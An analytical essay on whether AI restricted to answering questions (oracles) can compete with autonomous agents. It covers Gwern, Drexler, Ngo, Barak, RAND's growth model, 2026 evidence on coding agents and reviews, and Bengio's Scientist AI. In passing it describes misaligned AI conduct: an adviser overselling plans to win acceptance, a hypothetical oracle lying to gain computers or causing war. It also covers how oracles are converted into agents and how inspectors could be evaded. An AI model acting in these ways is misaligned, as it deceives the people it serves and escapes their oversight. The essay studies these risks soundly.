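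An oracle can also choose the tests, but people have to run them, and each choice depends on the last result. If a test takes people a week, ten tests in a row take ten weeks, while an agent with a robot laboratory that needs an hour per test finishes within a day. A rich project can make up part of the difference by running tests in parallel. Ten tests that each halve the range narrow it to one part in 1,024. With 31 furnaces, the project can divide the range into 32 parts in each round, so it reaches the same precision in two rounds, which take two weeks. The restriction causes long delays when learning takes many short rounds that cannot overlap.

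Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose not to act and so function as a tool. He added that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting helps, and enough time to make up for what it loses while exploring. He also admitted that agents are harder to build and may need far more computing power to train. So the proof, which compares the best possible designs, may not hold for the designs that a project in a race is able to build.

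Gwern's claim also does not establish that oracles must be less intelligent. He found useful choices at every level of a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI. Most of those choices happen before anyone uses the finished system, or inside it while it computes an answer. The last column of the table is an addition to his argument.

| What the system chooses | An example Gwern gives | Can an oracle project use it? |
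|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a question to study, and for how long | Translation systems that return to the important parts of a sentence | Yes |
| Which stored examples to learn from | Extra practice on hard cases | Yes |
| The design of the network | Automated search for better designs | Yes, if people start the search and install the result |
| Moves in a simulated world | AlphaGo's games against itself | Yes, during training |
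| Experiments in the real world | A robot arm that learns to grip by trying | Only through people |

A version of AlphaGo that only displayed its next move to a human player would be an oracle, and it would play just as well. The same reasoning applies to mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. An oracle project would probably fall furthest behind in drug development, diplomacy and war, where no simulation is good enough to replace experience.

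The boundary is also less clear than the table suggests, because an oracle can learn from what its users do with its answers. Gwern argued that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, had become something like an agent. He assumed that Google constantly tests changes on its users and keeps those that increase traffic to Maps. A company that trains an oracle on its customers' results is running experiments on them, even if every customer makes his own decisions. These experiments give an oracle with many users an advantage over one that serves a single government office.

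Gwern wrote that a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", and can only make its best guess from the data it already has. This was reasonable when systems trained on fixed data were mostly narrow and brittle. It would be wrong if a system trained that way could reason as well as the best agents and had little to gain from acting. Gwern later added a remark on how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

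### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputed the assumption that the most capable AI would be a single agent. He proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. A translation service might need deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but it takes in one text, returns another and stops. With enough services, including services that develop new ones, people could have everything they might want from a general agent. He called the result comprehensive AI services.

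His collection of services would also improve itself. He reasoned that as AI advances, it will gradually automate more human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Progress could become very fast without any machine rewriting its own code, because the improvement would happen across many separate tools and teams.

Some of Drexler's services act in the world, for example by driving cars or running laboratory experiments, and he accepted agents with narrow tasks. He argued that the world could do without a unified agent with open-ended goals, which is a much weaker restriction than allowing AI only to answer questions. An oracle project can rely on his argument for research, design and advice, but it gives up the services that act.

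This difference affects the speed of research. Drexler observed that people slow a research process only when they do one of the steps themselves. They can set its objectives, judge its results, or watch for trouble without delaying it. Suppose a hundred experiments run one after another, and each takes an hour. If a person takes eight hours to approve each one, the series takes 900 hours. If the person instead spends eight hours reviewing only the final result, it takes 108.

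This is a good answer to Gwern for basic AI research, but a strict oracle project can't use it, because software that starts a hundred experiments in a row without asking anybody is the scaffolding that turns a question-answering model into an agent. To use it, the project would have to permit automation inside its own laboratory and restrict its AI to answers everywhere else, which would leave the most strategically important work unrestricted.

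Drexler accepted that speed favours direct AI control in what he called tactical decisions, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares. But he thought quality matters more than speed in strategy, because leaders choose strategies over months or years. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose from a short list by instinct. Leaders could also approve swift responses in advance, as American nuclear planners do.

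Relying only on an oracle would therefore put a government at little disadvantage in cabinet decisions but at a considerable one in battle. The government could ask its oracle to design a missile-defence program, but a program that fires without human approval is itself a narrow agent. A state that refused to run such a program might lose its ships even if it had the better strategy.

Drexler also considered competition between advisers. An AI rewarded for results has an incentive to push its client into accepting its advice, because it tries to maximise P × V, where P is the chance that the client follows a plan and V is the plan's value if followed. Suppose one plan is worth 10 and has a 30% chance of acceptance, while another is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. The AI would either recommend the second, which scores 5.4 against 3, or exaggerate the merits of the first. Drexler suggested rewarding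 V alone, so that the AI would recommend the better plan and gain nothing by overselling it.

But he doubted that the market would reward honest advice. If developers compete for customers, the adviser with the most appealing advice may become the most popular, just as appealing news stories spread whether or not they are true. An honest oracle could then lose its customers to a flattering one before any agent competed with either.

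AI services wouldn't necessarily spread power, either. Drexler distinguished abilities that are enormous by present standards from Bostrom's superpowers, which only one party can hold at a time, so nobody has a superpower if many companies and states have similar services. But he thought automated AI research could give the leader a large lead over second place, and that such a lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage. He also thought it natural for human organisations to use AI services to pursue the power and resources that other writers feared machines would seek for themselves.

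He hoped people would prepare before anybody built a dangerous agent. They could use advanced AI to simulate contests between attackers and defenders, then deploy surveillance and defences with far larger resources than any attacker would have. An oracle could help design this system, but people or other machines would have to run it. A lone oracle project would need governments to cooperate well before its rivals finished their agents.

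Drexler's case would be weaker if buyers paid much more for one open-ended agent than for separate services that did the same work. It would also be weaker if rulers and company directors started handing strategic decisions to AI because those who still made these decisions themselves were losing.

### Ngo on combining the pieces

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replies directly to Drexler. Ngo accepted that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. But he saw a dilemma in the next stage, because more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

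Part of his reason was that many complex tasks do not divide neatly. To write the post, he had to keep revising a general impression of Drexler's ideas drawn from essays and conversations, and he couldn't see how to split that work between one service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. He also noted that, even on the relatively simple tasks of 2019, systems that learned a whole task were beating systems whose parts people had designed separately. And if many services need the same abilities, it is probably more efficient to merge them.

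A single oracle avoids some of this, because it can consider the whole problem when it works out an answer. But the work is divided once people have to carry the answer out. Somebody who carries out the fortieth step of a plan has to understand enough of the first thirty-nine to notice when circumstances have changed and they should ask the oracle again. If each of 200 steps requires half an hour of reading, the reading alone takes 100 hours of human work. An agent that has followed the plan from the beginning doesn't need to do that reading.

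Ngo also expected strong pressure to remove people. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep one. It could then combine its narrow systems into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

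That seems to conflict with Drexler's prediction that senior decision-makers will keep their authority, but the two men may be right about different operators. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive who slows the company down. They can't dismiss a ruler who controls the army, and he may accept a somewhat slower state to stay in charge. The oracle restriction might therefore last longest under the people outsiders have most reason to fear, at least until a rival state threatens them with something faster.

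Ngo thought people would eventually learn to build unified agents, which would overtake any system of services because they would be more efficient internally and would try harder to improve themselves. He did not want to rely on global coordination to prevent this. If he is right, an oracle project can lead for a while but needs to use that time to arrange something more durable. A system of limited parts, connected in ways that people designed and understood, would be good evidence against him if it kept up with unified systems on long and varied work.

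By 2023, both sides could cite developments in machine learning to support their views. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticised him for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* went further and thought that AI was already moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, with ChatGPT as an example. Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* that his report's abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

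The criticism is fair when applied to Drexler's picture of many specialised models, but it does little to weaken the idea of an oracle. A foundation model combines a great deal of knowledge in one system, and that system can still be restricted to answering questions. Combining knowledge even helps the oracle project, because its operator can consult one broad model instead of hundreds of narrow ones. Ngo's argument about unified action is separate, and the chatbots of early 2023 provided little evidence for or against it.

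### Prediction as the source of intelligence

The computer scientist Boaz Barak drew a different lesson from language models. Developers first train such a model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. They then adapt it with written instructions and a much smaller amount of training, which uses material such as examples of good answers and ratings from people. Barak estimated that about 99.9% of the computing power for a model like GPT-3.5 went into prediction. He described the predictor as an "intelligence forklift" that supplies most of the capability, with a light adapter that turns it into a chatbot or an agent.

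Barak argued that prediction from fixed data uses computing power very efficiently. A model can take trillions of small learning steps if the correct next word is always available, but not if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. So as long as intelligence grows with computing power, most intelligence should come from prediction. Barak thought agents and tools would specialise. He did not deny that agents were useful or claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

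Barak's view contradicts Gwern's claim about intelligence but not his claim about speed. If Barak is right, a project that limits its AI to answering questions would have an AI nearly as intelligent as its rivals', because it would build the same predictor. It would lose only the speed and convenience of letting the AI act. The project's disadvantage would then depend almost entirely on how much of the work people have to carry out.

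The same estimate implies that the restriction would be easy to abandon. If the predictor takes 100 days to train, an adapter that uses a thousandth of the total computing power would take about two and a half hours to train on the same machines. This is a lower limit, because engineers would also need time to build and test the software. But an operator who was losing a race, or a thief who had copied the model, could turn an oracle into an agent far more quickly than they could build an agent from scratch, which gives rivals another reason to doubt an oracle-only promise.

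Computing power is a poor measure of what each stage contributes, though. A final stage that uses a thousandth of the total could still turn a model that can reproduce a great deal of known chemistry into one that can solve a new chemistry problem. Prediction also has a limit, as AlphaGo illustrates. It reached a professional level by learning to predict human moves, and improved further only by playing against itself. A predictor trained on everything people have written about engineering may likewise cover more of the field than any engineer without being much better than the best engineers at any one task.

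Barak's 99.9% figure described the models of its time. His view would be much weaker if developers began to spend a large share of their computing power on training models by trial and reward, and the models became much better at reasoning as a result. To keep its answers competitive, an oracle project would then have to let its model practise the same way, in simulation where possible and otherwise through people.

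## What autonomy added once chatbots became agents, 2022 to 2026

Gwern had predicted that users would move from tools to agents because they want results more than advice. Software developers were among the first who could choose between the two, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how their options changed. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested the next few lines as a developer typed, for the developer to accept or reject. After ChatGPT appeared that November, developers also asked chatbots questions and copied the answers into their programs, which is very close to using an oracle.

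Coding agents followed in early 2025, and at first developers watched them work. In May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that takes a written task, works on a remote computer without supervision and returns a finished set of changes for review. Some products can work either way, so agents don't divide neatly into supervised and autonomous ones.

Other professions moved more slowly. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, of whom 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code. The gap is partly due to the survey's wording, since trying a tool is easier than adopting it.

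### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, gives the largest estimate of what autonomy could be worth. Its economic model compares two imagined economies that are identical in 2025 and grow until 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents do any job at least as well as an average person, and firms can create more agents.

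Output in Tool World depends on capital K, technology A and the number of human workers L:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65.

In Agent World, N agents join the workforce, and each one does the work of ω people:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65.

If the agents do as much work in total as all the people, effective labour doubles and output rises by 57%, even with the same capital and technology. The economy can then spend part of the extra output on computers to run more agents, which produce more output. Sytsma also assumes that the price of computing falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level, and that from some year between 2026 and 2030 the number of agents can grow faster than the hardware.

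Tool World has no such loop. Its population grows by 0.7% a year at first and by 0.5% in 2045, and its AI only makes human researchers more productive. Tool World is therefore set up so that the number of people limits its growth, and Agent World should usually win.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Tool World grew by 2.0% a year on average, barely more than the 1.8% of an economy without AI, while Agent World grew by 5.8%. The average gap was 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median gap was 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times larger than Tool World's.

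The average ratio of 3.6 is higher than the average growth rates imply. Growth of 5.8% instead of 2.0% for twenty years would make the agent economy only about 2.1 times larger, or (1.058/1.020)^20. A few runs with explosive growth raise the average, and in some of them the agent economy ended up several orders of magnitude larger. Suppose that nine runs have a growth gap of 2 percentage points and a tenth has a gap of 20. The average gap is 3.8 points, but the agent economy is 1.5 times larger in each of the nine runs and 36 times larger in the tenth, so the average ratio is 4.9. The median gap of 2.6 points compounds to a ratio of about 1.7, which is a better guide to an ordinary run than 3.6.

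Tools beat agents in about 2% of the runs, by around a tenth of a point a year, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The model's equation for research in Agent World leaves out the help that tools give to human researchers, so a world with too few agents can fall behind. A real economy could keep its tools while it waited for better agents, so these runs don't necessarily contradict Gwern's argument that an agent can always act as a tool.

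### How much of the gap comes from autonomy

Tool World is a poor model of an economy with a superintelligent oracle. Sytsma describes its AI as a collection of narrow systems without general intelligence, and assumes that they make a researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive. An oracle that could provide a finished chip design or a new training algorithm might raise productivity far more. Sytsma therefore compares weak AI that can't act with strong AI that can, and some of the gap between the two scenarios comes from the difference in strength.

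The size of the gap also depends heavily on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, which nobody knows. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of a thousand and finds that it matters more than anything else in the model. He also assumes that human and AI workers are perfect substitutes. If the economy still needed people for some tasks, that would slow Agent World down too.

In the model, all agents are safe and do what people want, there are no destructive accidents, and no politician loses an election over lost jobs. Sytsma calculates that the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the total output of 2025 to make up for slower growth until 2045. A government that took the risk of a global catastrophe seriously could reasonably accept that large loss. Having agents begin to multiply a year earlier is worth about 60% of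 a year's output in the median case, so delaying them also means giving up a large gain.

The model has no rival countries, so it can't predict who would win a race, but it does show how the advantage of agents depends on their share of the research workforce. When agents make up less than a quarter of that workforce, growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World. When they make up at least 90%, annual growth is more than 25 percentage points higher by 2045. If this is right, a rival would gain little advantage over an oracle project by automating half of its research, but a large one by automating nearly all of it.

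Economists consider that second kind of world less likely than one with moderate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that they gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid progress and 47% to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories.

### More code than software

The measured gains from autonomy in real work are much smaller than those in the RAND model. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared the two over the following months.

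They measured output at several stages. A developer writes lines of code in files, records a bundle of changes as a "commit", and submits a larger set as a "pull request" for colleagues to review. Somebody later packages a version for users as a "release". The table gives output relative to that of a developer without AI, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column, which is not part of their results, divides the figure for all the tools by the figure for autocomplete.

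| Output | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times | 5.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times | 2.6 |
| Commits | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 2.1 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 2.5 times | 2.2 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 |

A developer who gave up agents would write less than a fifth as much code but release only about 15% less software. The 15% figure covers only autocomplete and supervised agents, because the autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves. Adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, released 29% more software, while the effect was close to zero for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex.

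The ratios probably exaggerate what the ability to act adds, because the agent users also had much better models. They adopted their tool in 2025, while the autocomplete users adopted theirs in 2022. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect rose sharply when a new model appeared late in 2025, and they think better models explain most of the effect's growth over time. They did not study chatbots separately, but a developer who asks a 2026 chatbot for a complete program gets far more help than one who accepts a few suggested lines from a 2022 model.

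The developers also chose when to adopt a tool, perhaps because they were about to start a busy project. To estimate the effect of this timing, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. The increase for supervised agents was 109%, so busy periods can explain only a small part of it.

### Why so much code led to so few releases

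Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of stages, at each of which people combine the output of the previous stage with work of their own. If output at one stage grows by a factor G while people do the same amount of work at the next, output there grows by

(θ × G^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily more output from the previous stage can make up for missing human work. The autocomplete results are best fit by θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ = −3. A low σ means extra code is of little use unless somebody has time to deal with it.

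In this model, unlimited code (an infinite G) would raise the number of changed files by 59%, commits by 32%, pull requests by 20%, projects by 14% and releases by only 9%. The measured increase in releases from autocomplete was 10%, so on these numbers autocomplete had already delivered about all the extra releases that writing code faster could. The model is highly simplified, as its designers acknowledge, and it holds human effort at the later stages fixed.

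Agents did better than this because they also took over some of the later work. Autonomous agents increased commits by 34% and pull requests, which they can open themselves, by 72%. The ability to act was most valuable where it removed a step a person would otherwise have had to do.

Even a released product has little value if nobody uses it. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. An oracle's operator would face the same obstacle with any product that has to win customers.

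### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software firm whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The firm paid for AI coding tools without limits. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

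The average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many, though some of this growth might have happened without AI. When He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, their preferred estimate was that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. They regard even this as closer to an upper limit than to what an average firm could expect. The gain was 44% in newer codebases but only 12% in old ones, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

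The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The firm dealt with this mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. About half of all pull requests were approved by a person without comment, both before and after.

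The firm did not have to undo changes more often than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues could not measure defects that take longer to appear, or how hard the new code would be to maintain.

A strict oracle project would have to keep a person at this step, but it could not easily make that person pay attention. An engineer who approves every change within seconds satisfies the rule that a person must decide, but in practice he has let the machine act. The restriction then barely slows the project and gives outsiders almost no protection.

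AI developers show some of the same drift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written changes was about 8 points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

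### Research inside the AI companies

AI research is the most important work in a race to build more powerful AI, and AI companies publish almost all the figures on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. An oracle could explain how to reproduce the results, but a person would have to run every step.

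Human code review had also become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The Decoder summarised one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each person would then have to check at least a hundred times as much work as now, or leave most of it unchecked.

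In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. If that 26% were a share of working time, and the work took no time once Claude led it, research and development as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest, so the true gain could be larger.

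OpenAI said the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. By this it meant a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days for, while people still choose the priorities. People had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. But an agent that needs help once in an afternoon still takes up much less of its user's time than an oracle would.

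The most useful figure for estimating how much a laboratory's research slows if it uses AI only to answer questions comes from Anthropic, which used agents extensively. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. If Anthropic is right, it was working less than twice as fast as a similar laboratory with no AI would have, and so less than twice as fast as one that used AI only for answers.

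The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the company's work had not sped up. If agents did their share ten times faster than people, but the work as a whole went less than twice as fast, then at least 44% of the original work was still going at its old speed. Some of that was people thinking and reviewing, and some was probably waiting for experiments to finish, which an oracle project would also have had to do.

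The estimate of less than twofold covers one company in one month, and the share of research that Claude led had risen quickly over the previous six months. The disadvantage of restraint in AI research could therefore be modest in 2026 and much larger a year or two later.

### Answers on their own

Mathematics shows how much an AI can contribute with text alone. OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts in October 2026 that took no laboratory, supplier or army to produce, and many came with proofs that a computer can check. A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will have to check those themselves.

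To produce such work, an oracle may need to test thousands of attempts against a proof checker before it answers. A project that required a person to start each test would lose most of the advantage, while one that automated the checking inside the oracle would lose very little. Proof checking lets the oracle influence only its own answer.

Advice helps less when the person receiving it has to do difficult manual work. In a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), novices who attempted laboratory work with advice from mid-2025 AI models did not do significantly better than novices without it.

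### Where the restraint cost is large and where it is small

The bottleneck formula shows why the same restriction can slow one kind of work slightly and another severely. The shares of human or physical work in the table are invented, but they follow the pattern of the evidence above. In the table, AI does the rest of the work 100 times faster than people.

| Kind of work | Share left at the old speed with an oracle | Share left with agents | Restraint cost |
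|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with computer-checked proofs | 5% | 4% | 1.2 |
| Laboratory work without robots | 70% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Software that people review carefully | 50% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Software that AI reviews | 25% | 5% | 4.3 |

In both mathematics and laboratory work, an oracle project would keep up equally well with rivals that use agents, but for opposite reasons. Almost nothing is left to do in mathematics after the answer, while laboratory work involves so many physical steps that an agent also has to wait for them. The oracle project would pull ahead of the rest of the world only in mathematics.

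The restraint cost is highest in work that a computer can do from start to finish. In the third row, people spend half the original time running, testing and reviewing the oracle's code. Agents take over the running and testing, but human review still slows the work. In the fourth row, AI does the reviewing as well. This also helps the oracle project, because its engineers can ask for a review and then approve the change, but they still have to run and test everything themselves.

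Automating the last human steps therefore speeds up the agent project far more than automating the first ones. Agents without automated review are 3.3 times faster than people without AI, and agents with it are almost 17 times faster. Sytsma found a similar threshold for whole economies, through a different mechanism. In 2026, most of the measured work was still well short of that threshold because people still reviewed, chose and waited.

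A project deciding whether to restrict its AI can't rely on rivals continuing to have people check their AI's work. The firm that He and colleagues studied went from having an AI check a fifth of its changes to more than four-fifths in little over a year, though nobody had proved that the AI reviewer was as good as a person. A rival under pressure could do the same, and an estimate of the competitive disadvantage of restricting an AI, made while the rival's people were still checking the work, would soon be out of date.

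## Proposals to build powerful AI without agency, 2023 to 2026

While AI companies were turning chatbots into agents, a few researchers proposed building very capable AI with no goals of its own. This non-agentic AI would predict and explain, and could take the form of an oracle. The most developed proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had known the arguments about losing control of AI for more than a decade but had paid them little attention while working to make AI smarter. After ChatGPT appeared, he began to fear for his children and grandchild, and in 2023 he began working seriously on the problem.

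### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called the Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The user supplies a question X, with any relevant background, and a possible answer Y. The machine returns the probability that Y is true given X.

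The Scientist AI's answer averages the predictions of every plausible theory, weighted by how well each theory fits the data and how briefly it can be stated. In the usual version of this method, the weight halves with every extra bit of length. Suppose two theories about a new battery fit all the tests equally well, but one takes two more bits to write down. The shorter theory gets 80% of the weight and the longer one 20%. If the shorter theory gives a 1% chance of fire and the longer one 60%, the Scientist AI answers 12.8%. A system that used only the most likely theory would answer 1%, and the operator might build the battery.

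Bengio and colleagues think that an AI needs three things to be dangerous in the way an uncontrolled agent would be: intelligence, goals and means of acting. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has almost no means of acting, and a weighing scale can only display a number. The Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, no goals, and no means of acting except stating probabilities. They argue that removing either goals or means of acting should prevent most of the danger, but they restrict both in case one restriction fails.

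The system would keep no memory of earlier questions, which is meant to prevent it from developing goals. An operator who uses it to run a two-year programme must therefore supply the programme's history with each request for advice. Software can do this, so the delay is small, and the history stays in files that the programme's staff and inspectors can read.

The Scientist AI can also choose experiments, an ability Gwern considered one of the main advantages of agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty. Suppose two theories are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If both predict that a test will succeed half the time, its result can't help decide between them. If one predicts success 90% of the time and the other 10%, the test removes 0.53 bits on average, so the operator should run that one. The operator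 still has to want the answer and run the test himself. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), points out that the system has no drive to find out which theory is right, and if nobody asks it for an experiment, it keeps averaging the two.

### Two concessions about agents and races

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user can turn the Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by adding scaffolding that acts on its answers and feeds back the results. They expect somebody might do this for military or economic gain. A user could also ask the unmodified system how to make a biological weapon or how to suppress his political opponents.

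Their technical remedy is a guardrail, a second copy of the Scientist AI that estimates how much harm an answer would do and blocks it if the risk is above some limit. They say it won't be enough without laws, international treaties and security around the system. Like Bostrom's oracle that refuses dangerous questions, the guardrail does little to restrain an operator who sets the limit.

They also write that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and that the only solution is global coordination. They hope governments will find it easier to agree if they can get many of AI's benefits safely.

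A small calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much this hope could matter. Suppose a state gets v if it keeps to an agreement not to build agents, D if it cheats and gets away with it, and r if others catch it and the race resumes. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, the state does better by keeping its word when v is greater than (1 − q)D + qr, which means

q > (D − v)/(D − r).

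Let D be 1 and r be 0.3. If the agreement forbids all powerful AI and v is only 0.4 for each state, inspectors have to catch 86% of cheats. If it allows oracles, and they are useful enough to raise v to 0.8, inspectors have to catch only 29%. These numbers are invented, and v would be lower if an economy with tools grew as slowly as it does in Sytsma's model. But allowing oracles could still make it much easier for states to agree not to race, even if an oracle would certainly lose a race.

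The proposal can therefore survive the need for coordination, but a single project can't expect to win with a Scientist AI while its rivals build agents. The ease of conversion is a bigger problem, because it makes cheating hard to catch. Barak's estimate implied that retraining a predictor as an agent might take hours, and writing a program around the predictor to make it an agent requires no retraining. Suppose inspectors arrive at random, once every 30 days on average. A state that needs t days to turn its oracle into an agent and gain an unbeatable lead is caught with probability 1 − e^(−t/30). If it needs two months, the probability is 86%, but if it needs three days, it is only 10%.

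In this example, the agreement holds if winning with a converted oracle takes more than about ten days. It would probably hold in a slow takeoff but fail in a fast one, unless inspectors could monitor the computers continuously. A ban on all powerful AI gives inspectors much more time, because a cheater has to train a new system first, but it also increases the incentive to cheat.

Even under a successful agreement to build only oracles, someone might run an agent in secret. People who followed an oracle's advice would then have to defend themselves at human speed. The three main uses that Bengio and colleagues give for their system are ordinary science, guardrails for other people's agents, and safer research into superintelligent AI, so they were not proposing a world with only oracles.

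### Putting the agency into separate code

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose central component, the Predictor, only estimates whether statements are true. Before training, software labels almost all the human-written text as claims that somebody made. For example, the Predictor is given the statement "this author wrote that the Earth is flat" and has to infer what would explain it, including whether the Earth is flat. A much smaller set of statements, such as proved theorems and the recorded output of computer programs, is labelled as fact. Users can then ask the Predictor what is true, whereas an ordinary language model tends to answer with what a person would say.

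Developers must never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. If they did, it might learn to give answers that change the world in some preferred direction. In the interview, Bengio described an oracle trained to maximise its correct predictions over all future time. Such an oracle might lie to get more computers, or cause a war because a world without people is easier to predict.

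The argument for safety rests on how unlikely a dangerous Predictor is to arise by chance. To help bring about a large disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in many related questions, in a consistent way. Take all the Predictors that fit the training data equally well, and let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any such group before training. Let C be the most by which training could multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most

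C × R.

If R were one in 10³⁰ and training multiplied it by a million, the probability would be at most one in 10²⁴. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because so many errors would have to fit together, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards those errors. Both arguments are plausible but theoretical, and the estimate of C assumes no accidental connection between what training rewards and what makes a Predictor dangerous.

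The guarantee covers only goals that the Predictor might develop by itself. It does not cover people's use of an honest Predictor to do harm, or the safety of agents built around one. It also holds only if nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions to steer the answers.

Any agency comes from what Bengio and colleagues call "explicit, auditable scaffolding code". This code determines which questions to ask and what to do with the answers, and the guardrail checks each action before the code carries it out. In the interview, Bengio explained that such a system could choose an action by asking the Predictor how likely each option is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. With a 1% limit on harm, the system would reject an action with a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of harm, and pick one with a 70% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of harm.

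The Predictor is still an oracle, but the whole system is an agent. This arrangement helps an inspector, who can read the goal in a program instead of guessing it from billions of numbers inside a neural network. But a programmer can change that goal after the inspection by editing one line. Auditable code is most useful if the inspector can also confirm that the company is running it.

Letting software act on the answers removes most of the disadvantage of restraint. In the earlier bottleneck example, relying on people made the oracle project about seven times slower than its rival. A guarded agent needs people for much less of the work. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that adding an equally capable Scientist AI as a guardrail would roughly double the computing a company needs, and Bengio agreed. Even if this halved the number of agents the company could run, its disadvantage would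 be a factor of two instead of seven.

But the operator would no longer depend on as many people who might refuse to help him. If code does the work, the remaining obstacle is a guardrail whose limit he may be able to change. The 2026 design is therefore better suited to competition than an oracle-only project, but it does less to spread power.

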